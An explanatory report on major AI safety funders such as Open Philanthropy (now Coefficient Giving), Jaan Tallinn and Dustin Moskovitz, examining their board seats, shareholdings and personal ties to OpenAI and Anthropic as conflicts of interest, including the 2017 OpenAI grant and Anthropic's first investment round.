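# AI safety funders and their ties to frontier AI companies

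## The funders, the companies and the meaning of a conflict of interest

AI safety funders are people and organisations that give substantial money to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Their money pays for technical research, policy work and training for the people who do both. Much of that work concerns a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the largest funders, or people who worked for them, have also invested in these companies, sat on their boards, married their founders or taken jobs at them. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether those ties served safety, compromised it or made little difference.

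### The cast

The largest fortune in the field came from Facebook, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded. In 2011 he and Cari Tuna, now his wife, started a foundation called Good Ventures. In late 2025 Forbes India put his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in the foundation. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. A separate organisation finds and recommends its grants.

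That organisation was called Open Philanthropy during most of the events that matter here. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. For most of its history its people had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and the new name was meant to signal that other donors were welcome. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, with more than $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures. The couple's foundation therefore still provided about four-fifths of the money.

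Coefficient funds work on about a dozen causes, including AI, malaria, lead poisoning and the treatment of farm animals. This mix comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with each dollar or hour. Many safety funders and AI company employees also come from this movement.

The funders discussed here use three legal forms, which differ in how much the public can see. A private foundation is a charity, usually funded by one family, that US law requires to pay out a minimum each year and publish its grants. A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later, and the public record need not link a grant to the donor. A charitable LLC is an ordinary limited liability company that its owners use for giving. It has no tax exemption of its own, but it has more freedom to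 buy shares or pay for lobbying and little duty to disclose anything. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving involves all three. Forbes India reported that most of it goes through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds. Coefficient is an LLC with several affiliated nonprofits, according to an Associated Press interview with Tuna in The Independent (2025).

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the other long-standing individual donor. Since 2019 he has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, assess applications to SFF in place of permanent programme officers, and the donor funds the grants. In 2025 SFF recommended about $34 million across 88 grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of that money as funding for AI. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first investment round.

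A third source of money was the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched in February 2022 to make grants for the long-term future, including grants for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. By then, FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It is now a for-profit company in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake. A group of former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a rival with safety as its declared purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests.

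### How much of the money comes from how few

The fullest recent count of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund, an online platform for grants, appears in its own table. The bulletin's figures for AI safety funding, in millions of dollars, are below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
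| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders together | about 32 | about 138 |

Coefficient's share is about 72% of the listed total for 2025 and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Both percentages are rough because Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information, some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and Astralis's cell for 2025 is blank although it was already making grants that year. The table also leaves out governments and what the AI companies spend on safety themselves.

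Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists. One covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, which may make the total too high, but the lists also omit some very large awards, including a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution that Coefficient announced in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives different totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding: $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on the way for 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The two figures for 2025 differ but are of the same order of magnitude, and by either one Coefficient gave several times as much as the next funder on the list.

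The expected drop from 72% to 54% is partly diversification, but the largest new entrant is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI and whose AI resilience team reports to an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the safety grants it was finalising in June. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the other big funders have been around for a long time.

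Counting organisations also understates how concentrated the funding is. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main round in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He and Tallinn also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant process that expects to give away about $45 million in its first round. An applicant that Coefficient turns down and SFF accepts may still be receiving Moskovitz's money, which also funds Coefficient.

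The ties of a few people matter to the whole field because funding is concentrated. If a funder with a twentieth of the money favoured a company in which its donor held shares, a researcher who objected could apply elsewhere. That is much harder when one organisation supplies half the money or more. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Coefficient Giving's position in some causes to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, though it concedes that AI safety has several other funders. Coefficient's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the philanthropy in this area and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It also reported that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source.

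Few people make the decisions, too. By Manifund's count, 43 of the staff who work on Coefficient's grants are on AI-focused teams. A new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million, according to Coefficient's hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). In a group this small, a friendship or a job offer that would be trivial in a large government agency can have some influence.

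### What a conflict of interest is

The most careful definition comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out its two main terms in 1993, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), written by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, built on his work. A primary interest is the purpose that a professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of research. A secondary interest is anything else that might influence the decision, such as money, advancement, recognition, or favours to friends and family. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action about the primary one.

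Because the definition requires only a risk of undue influence, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, and finding one is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. The committee gave two reasons for not basing a policy on the common objection that people should be judged by their actual decisions. First, outsiders can almost never establish what motivated someone, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Second, the people affected by a decision often cannot tell whether it was good or bad until the harm is done. Most secondary interests are not disreputable. Wanting one's shares to rise is normal, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a professional decision.

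This is harder to apply to philanthropy. A doctor owes a duty to a patient, but it is less obvious to whom a billionaire owes one when he gives away his own money. Open Philanthropy's staff clearly had a duty to find the grants that would do the most good, and a stake in a grantee or a close relative on its payroll could distort their judgment. Moskovitz's own duty is looser, and rests on the charitable purpose for which the tax system gives relief and on the trust of the legislators and researchers who rely on work he pays for. Someone who thinks donors may spend as they like will see fewer conflicts here than someone who thinks policy research should come from people with nothing to gain from its conclusions.

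The ties between safety funders and AI companies are of four kinds:

- Shares: Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million.
- Board roles: Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when his organisation made its grant. (A board observer, by contrast, attends meetings but has no vote.)
- Family and friendship: Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
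- Past or future employment: the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease, as Coefficient's chief executive told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Rules tend to focus on shares. The National Academies' committee thought this reasonable because money is easier to measure than affection or ambition, which makes a rule about it easier to apply fairly, and not because money corrupts more. In a small field where people have lived together and worked for the same employers for years, a rule about shares alone will miss many conflicts of interest.

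A board seat can also create what the committee calls a conflict of obligation, which is different from a conflict of interest. A director owes a duty to the organisation on whose board he sits, and if he also runs a foundation, he owes a duty to that as well. A conflict of obligation arises when both duties are legitimate but call for different actions, and neither duty takes priority in advance.

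Many codes distinguish "actual" from "perceived" conflicts. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* entry, for example, covers "a real or perceived risk". In ordinary use, a grantmaker has an actual conflict if she owns shares in a company that her grants affect. If she sold them years ago but a critic believes she still has them, the conflict is only perceived. The 2009 committee advised against using the two terms because they lead people to think that a conflict is "actual" only once it has distorted a decision. The committee argued that by then the problem is mainly some other kind of misconduct. A loose category of "perceived" conflicts also lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge.

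Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Under the committee's definition, Moskovitz had an actual conflict before the move, not just a perceived one, because he held shares in a company whose prospects the couple's grants might affect. This was true even if the shares never influenced a grant.

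Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people are affected, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Safety funders do badly on several of these criteria. Early shares in a start-up can multiply in value, a board seat lasts for years, grantmakers have wide discretion, and the funders themselves regard the stakes as enormous. Outside review is also thin, and Coefficient Giving (2025) itself counts poor feedback loops among philanthropy's persistent weaknesses. These factors don't settle whether a given tie was a mistake, because the committee also held that an institution may accept a conflict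 when the benefits of the relationship exceed the risks and safeguards are in place. Defenders of the OpenAI seat and the Anthropic investment argue that their benefits justified the risks in this way.

### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety work, and in December OpenAI's founders launch it as a nonprofit.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI, and Karnofsky takes a board seat.
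- May 2021: Anthropic raises its first round, $124 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the investors.
- 2022: FTX buys into Anthropic in the spring and collapses in November.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- Early 2025: Moskovitz and Tuna move their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
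- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI are planning to list their shares on the stock market later in the year, according to Smith.
- 22 October 2026: Coefficient announces that when it or Good Ventures invests in an AI company, the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Defenders of the ties think a board seat or a stake was worth having because it gave people who worried about the technology some say in how companies built it. Critics within AI safety reply that the money sped up an AI race. Critics in politics and industry say instead that the charities serve the commercial interests of one company, Anthropic. Much of the dispute is about whether the seats and shares gave the funders any real influence over the companies, whether the ties changed which grants the funders made, and whether a conflict goes away if a funder discloses the tie, withdraws the conflicted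 person from the decision (recusal) or disposes of the shares (divestment).

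## The case for a board seat: Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit and little more than a year old. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasoning on the grant's web page, mainly because of the grant's size and unusual structure. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

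### What the money bought

OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which a grantee can spend on any part of its work, together with the partnership, which would give the funder a say in the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy then held talks with OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations, and its own technical advisors. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI.

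Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He also meant to press for intensive analysis of the policy problems advanced AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to connect OpenAI with people who studied the risks, such as those at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

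The grant bought no shares, because it went to a nonprofit, which has none to sell. Good Ventures lists it among its own grants as general support. As far as the public record shows, Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation hold no stake in OpenAI, whereas Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, however, has disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who went to work there after the grant.

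### The argument for getting close

Open Philanthropy's case began with a forecast about which organisations would matter. Its staff were interested in "transformative AI", their term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy argued roughly as follows:

1. A few organisations in industry were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers.
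2. Such organisations would probably be essential to reducing the risks. Safety researchers would need a good place to work, especially if industry became more important relative to universities. A leading lab could also make the subject respectable, and would help shape policy discussions if transformative AI looked close.
3. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Vicarious, another AI company, might have fitted it too, but it published too little for the funder to be confident.
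4. Close involvement with one of these organisations was therefore among the most effective ways to get more safety work done, both inside it and elsewhere. It would also teach the funder about AI research and introduce it to leading researchers.
5. OpenAI was an attractive partner because its leaders seemed to share the funder's values but had started from different assumptions, and both sides were uncertain enough to learn from each other.

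The money itself was therefore secondary. Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but said "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

The concern with respectability came partly from the history of other fields. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, Karnofsky said that his staff had studied cases in which people tried to build a scientific field and stunted it instead. Nanotechnology and, he believed, cryonics were examples. Enthusiasts had attracted hype and press coverage but had not built strong connections to scientists, and the topics became very hard to work on in universities. He wanted to avoid that mistake with AI alignment. A safety funder that worked closely with a respected lab was less likely to look like an outsider making trouble for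 the field.

The forecast has held up well. OpenAI and DeepMind became two of the leading frontier AI companies, and a funder that ignored industry in 2017 would have misjudged where the important decisions would be made. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was probably the only one of the two where a foundation could get a board seat.

The argument is weaker where it moves from the importance of these organisations to the funder's ability to change them. Open Philanthropy's main evidence was that OpenAI's leaders seemed to agree with it. When OpenAI launched, it stressed the need to distribute AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be the wrong strategy if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later published material closer to that view, and by March 2017 the funder was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", though it expected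 that some might return.

Karnofsky himself described the problem with this kind of evidence when he told 80,000 Hours that practically everyone who advises a philanthropist hopes for money, now or in the future, and doesn't want to be on the philanthropist's bad side. OpenAI had come to Open Philanthropy looking for money. Its leaders may have been sincere about safety, but Open Philanthropy had a limited ability to tell.

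The usefulness of a board seat also depends on whether an organisation's leaders agree with the new director. If they already do, he has less to change, and if they come to disagree with him on something important, one vote may not be enough. The case for the seat was therefore strongest if OpenAI's leaders were undecided and willing to listen, which is more or less what Open Philanthropy believed about them. But Open Philanthropy gave little reason to expect this to last once the technology became valuable.

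### Why the grant was so large

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why OpenAI was getting so much more money than other groups working on AI risk. It said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" but gave several partial reasons.

One factor in the grant was Open Philanthropy's general attitude to risk. It considered AI an outstanding cause and was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based" and told 80,000 Hours to expect many more failures than successes from it.

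Open Philanthropy also thought that work on AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead. It preferred a relationship that would help it react to many possible situations over a bet on a particular line of research. Much of its other AI funding similarly aimed to build a field of people who could respond to whatever happened.

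The last reason was that OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere, so it could take $30 million without coming to rely on a single funder. Open Philanthropy usually hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's budget, and the other groups it supported in this area were often too small to do the same.

One of those groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on AI safety for years before the subject became popular. That October it received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got over the same length of time. The grant was still meant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017).

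Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI differently. In 2016 it had given MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It found the technical quality of the work hard to evaluate, and worried that a large grant would signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. It increased the funding after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Even then, the balance of its advisors' opinions left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value, but it thought the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, mainly because it was so unlike what others were doing.

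Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for the quality and distinctiveness of its safety research, and OpenAI for its likely position when powerful AI arrived. The eightfold difference will seem reasonable to someone who believes that position matters most, but very strange to someone who thinks a safety grant should buy safety research, since MIRI spent its money on risk reduction and most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Even added together, the general-support grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 come to about $14.6 million, less than half of the single grant to OpenAI.

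*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), a blog post from the month after the announcement, argues that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than money for the seat. Hoffman disagreed with the view that the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. If the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a donor arriving a year later would see who had funded OpenAI and take its good standing as a consensus.

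Readers disputed this in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Another noted that OpenAI's billion dollars were pledges, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the cash it could actually spend. Hoffman found this plausible but no more comforting. If the money really did help OpenAI expand, he objected to it on the ground that OpenAI's work increased the risk. (Whether OpenAI would have grown just as fast without the grant is still in dispute.)

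Hoffman was inferring from the price and had no direct evidence of what OpenAI wanted. But he was right to count endorsement as a downside. Open Philanthropy had held back money from MIRI in 2016 partly because of what a large grant would signal. Its public case for the far larger OpenAI grant contains no comparable discussion of how others would interpret the grant.

### Friends and family at OpenAI

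A short section on relationships appears near the end of the grant's page. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's disclosure was specific and included names, and anyone who looked up the grant could read it. (The organisation later changed its disclosure policy.) But the disclosure did not cover what anyone had done about the ties, and two other facts make that omission important.

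Open Philanthropy wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its technical advisors again while discussing the grant. At least two of them, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. Other advisors may have reached the same view without them, and it would not have been an unusual one. Amodei and Christiano may also have stayed out of any discussion of their own employer, but the published account mentions no such precaution.

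The approval process raises a similar problem. In his February 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that he and Tuna were the ones who approved grants. Open Philanthropy deliberately kept the number of decision makers low so that the person who knew a field best could take risks without persuading a committee. If the same two people were approving grants in March 2017, one of them, Karnofsky, was about to join OpenAI's board and marry the sister of one of its researchers. Nothing on the grant's page indicates that he stepped aside.

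Under the National Academies' definition, this was a conflict of interest, because Karnofsky had close personal ties that gave him reason to think well of OpenAI. The conflict isn't evidence that he recommended the grant as a favour to his housemates. The strategic argument for the grant was coherent, and people with no friends at OpenAI accepted it.

Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships as something readers should know when judging the grant, but earlier on the same page it had counted them as an advantage. It wrote that both organisations were in San Francisco and that "some informal relationships already exist" between their staff, and it expected this to help them communicate productively.

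A funder's personal ties can be both a source of information and a conflict of interest. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the most valuable information for a funder is often what people will only tell someone they trust, such as who is good at their job. Open Philanthropy encouraged its programme officers to spend a great deal of time getting to know people in their fields, and paid for dinners with them. When the interviewer asked whether friendship with grantees conflicted with holding them to account, Karnofsky called it "a huge tension" and said he wished he had more to say about what to do. In its introduction to a later interview with him, 80,000 Hours wrote that his marriage to Anthropic's president gave him "both conflicts of interest and a front-row seat to recent events". It added that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest financial supporter.

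The trust that makes a friend candid also makes it painful to turn him down, and someone who learns about an organisation from the people he lives with will tend to hear their side. The friendship helps while the funder is gathering information but does harm when the funder decides, so a foundation can keep much of the benefit if the well-connected person reports what he knows and somebody else makes the decision. This would have been awkward at Open Philanthropy in 2017, because the well-connected person ran it and the board seat was for him.

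The existing friendships also weaken part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy listed a better understanding of AI research and closer relationships with top researchers among the benefits of the partnership. But Karnofsky already had some of that, since he lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, who could teach him a lot about the field and introduce him to their colleagues. The grant therefore has to be justified mainly by what he could do with a director's vote and formal responsibility for safety and governance, which he could not get through friendship.

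### How Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant

Open Philanthropy listed three questions to ask later:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Did OpenAI still seem to be one of the few leading AI research groups, in its talent and its chances of building transformative AI?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues about risk?

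Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply at the end of the three years, when it would consider a renewal. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks, whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one, or both.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for writing these questions down in advance, but the first two are easy to satisfy. The first would get a good answer if the partnership taught Open Philanthropy something but didn't change OpenAI. An organisation could satisfy the second by racing ahead carelessly. The harder test was whether the involvement was tangibly helping. Karnofsky was best placed to judge that, but he would have been assessing his own work as a director. By then he also owed OpenAI a director's duty, so he was on both sides of any decision about renewal.

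Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews or a decision about renewal. In November 2025, more than five years after the term ended, the grant's page still described the 2017 plans and gave no outcome. MIRI, by contrast, had further grants on the public record in 2019 and 2020. The lack of a renewal for OpenAI is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy judged the grant, because OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and could raise far larger sums from investors. The reviews may have taken place in private, but outsiders cannot compare the results with the questions that the funder set itself. This is a serious gap for a grant justified almost entirely by its expected influence.

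### Karnofsky's later defence

The remaining evidence comes mostly from Karnofsky's interviews. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), recorded at an effective altruism conference, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked him which lesser-known grants excited him. Karnofsky mentioned the OpenAI grant as one people would already know about, then moved on to others. He was evidently still pleased with it about a year after it began, though he gave no reasons.

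In January 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy tried hard to understand the downsides of a big decision beforehand, and generally went ahead if the benefits still seemed greater. He said it did not try to avoid harm at all costs, because anything a philanthropist does has unintended effects.

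He conceded that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad if everything else is equal, and he understood why some people thought OpenAI had done net harm by contributing to the progress and the hype. He didn't agree, though he called the question "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and he guessed that it cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place.

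He then judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, at what he called a crucial time for its governance, and he thought there had been important benefits. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict. As printed, he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The second half of that sentence and the surrounding text suggest that he did consider it one of the better ones.

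The separation is logically fair. Even if OpenAI has made the world more dangerous, the grant could have been good if a safety-minded director made OpenAI less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. But showing this requires identifying decisions that went differently because Karnofsky was on the board, and on the podcast he named none. He was also judging his own work, and he had an interest in OpenAI through his wife, who by then was president of one of its main rivals. It is hard to say which way this would bias him.

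By the summer of 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and making a broader case for safety-minded people inside frontier companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he argued that these companies can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that competitors might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require of everyone, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. As in 2017, he thought much of the work had to happen where people build the technology. But these are ways for one company to affect the others, and they depend less on whether one outside director can persuade the board.

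## The case for investing: Anthropic's first backers

Open Philanthropy's money for OpenAI was a gift, but four years later two of the largest donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, bought shares in a rival, Anthropic. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually the first large round in which a start-up sells shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, private investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, along with some whom Anthropic did not name.

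Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems, to make them more reliable and easier to understand and steer. It believed that researchers had to study safety on large models because some problems appear only at scale. Investors therefore couldn't fund the safety research without also helping Anthropic build powerful models.

At least two of the five named backers were already funding safety work elsewhere. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn had given to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had donated $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, before their foundation funded the OpenAI grant. The Center for Emerging Risk Research has since become Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic.

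Press accounts differ on whose money Moskovitz used. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy. But Anthropic named Moskovitz himself as an investor, as did Forbes India, which interviewed Tuna. The distinction matters because a charity would have had to use any gains for charitable purposes, while Moskovitz could have kept his. He was also the main source of the money that Open Philanthropy's staff gave away.

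Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again in 2022, when Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt among the investors in that round.

### Tallinn's reasons, from DeepMind onwards

In 2009, while looking for something to do after Skype, Tallinn met Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, whose essays had convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous. Two years later he made a similar investment in DeepMind. In *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, a 2023 Newsweek essay, Tallinn wrote that his strategy was to promote Yudkowsky's arguments while having access to the research. He kept investing in AI companies "in order to have a voice of concern from the inside". According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he told the Estonian business daily Äripäev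 that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people.

Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board gave him more access than he had as a shareholder. When Google bought the company in 2014, he took part in the discussions that led Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of the sale. He wrote that this "ultimately failed", though it had felt like progress at the time. The sale also exposed a weakness in the strategy. An investor has a claim to be heard while he owns part of a company, but if a larger company buys him out, he depends on whatever promises he obtained before the sale.

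His second reason was that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care," as he said in an April 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. If a company is going to sell a given number of shares anyway, he reasoned, it is better for someone worried about the technology to own them. Tallinn later told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he tried not to accelerate the companies he invested in, and so was always a small investor.

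Tallinn offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, but in the end put no money in, according to Semafor. Fortune had earlier called him an early backer of OpenAI. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

He told Semafor that it was great to have a new safety-focused lab, but also that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. He wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy.

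Tallinn did not take a board seat. He told Manifold in an April 2026 interview that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to slow AI development. Declining was sensible because it spared him conflicting duties to the company and the institute. But he still had a conflict of interest, because he was campaigning about Anthropic's industry while holding a financial stake in its success, and his shares eventually became worth far more than a director's normal pay.

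### What Moskovitz and Tuna wanted

Moskovitz and Tuna have given less detail about their reasons. Tuna told Forbes India that her husband invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". She also said the couple wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy, which was one reason for moving the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Moskovitz told the New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the article on the forum LessWrong. The newspaper described the investment as a second attempt. Moskovitz had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and Anthropic "was supposed to be different".

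The Times also reported that Moskovitz had served as a board observer at Anthropic. The role carries no vote and mostly provides information. For a safety funder this could be valuable. Someone who learns early that a company plans to train a much larger model, for instance, has more time to work out which outside research will be needed. But companies usually require observers to keep what they hear confidential. If Moskovitz learned something worrying at a board meeting, he might not have been free to tell the researchers he funded, or even the staff who recommended his grants. Karnofsky had a vote at OpenAI, whereas Moskovitz could only try to persuade the people who had one. (Whether either man changed much is a separate question.)

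Tuna's remark about profit fairly answers the charge that the couple invested because they saw an easy fortune. People familiar with Tallinn's investment similarly told CNBC that he didn't expect it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit. But if the backers thought they would probably make little or nothing, gains for charity cannot have been a large part of the case for investing in 2021, though they are a much better argument in hindsight. The case has to rest mainly on the other benefits of owning shares, such as access to the company and keeping out worse owners.

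### How a share differs from a grant

A grantmaker and an investor can provide the same sum for the same purpose and still have different interests. Open Philanthropy had staked its reputation on OpenAI, but it had no claim on the company's profits. A shareholder gets richer when the company becomes more valuable, whether because customers trust its careful testing or because it released a model before its competitors did.

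Tallinn's stake illustrates the size of the incentive. He paid about $60 million for his shares in 2021 and 2022 and still owned 1.15% of Anthropic after its last private funding round in May 2026, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. That round valued the company at $965 billion and his shares at about $11.1 billion. At the price Anthropic set for its listing that November, his shares were worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid.

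If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, and delaying a new model by three months for further safety tests reduced the company's value by 5%, a holder of 1.15% would lose $575 million on paper. That is about seventeen times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, recommended in grants in 2025. The holder might still want the delay, and Tallinn very likely would, but he would lose money from it, while a donor with no stake in the company would not.

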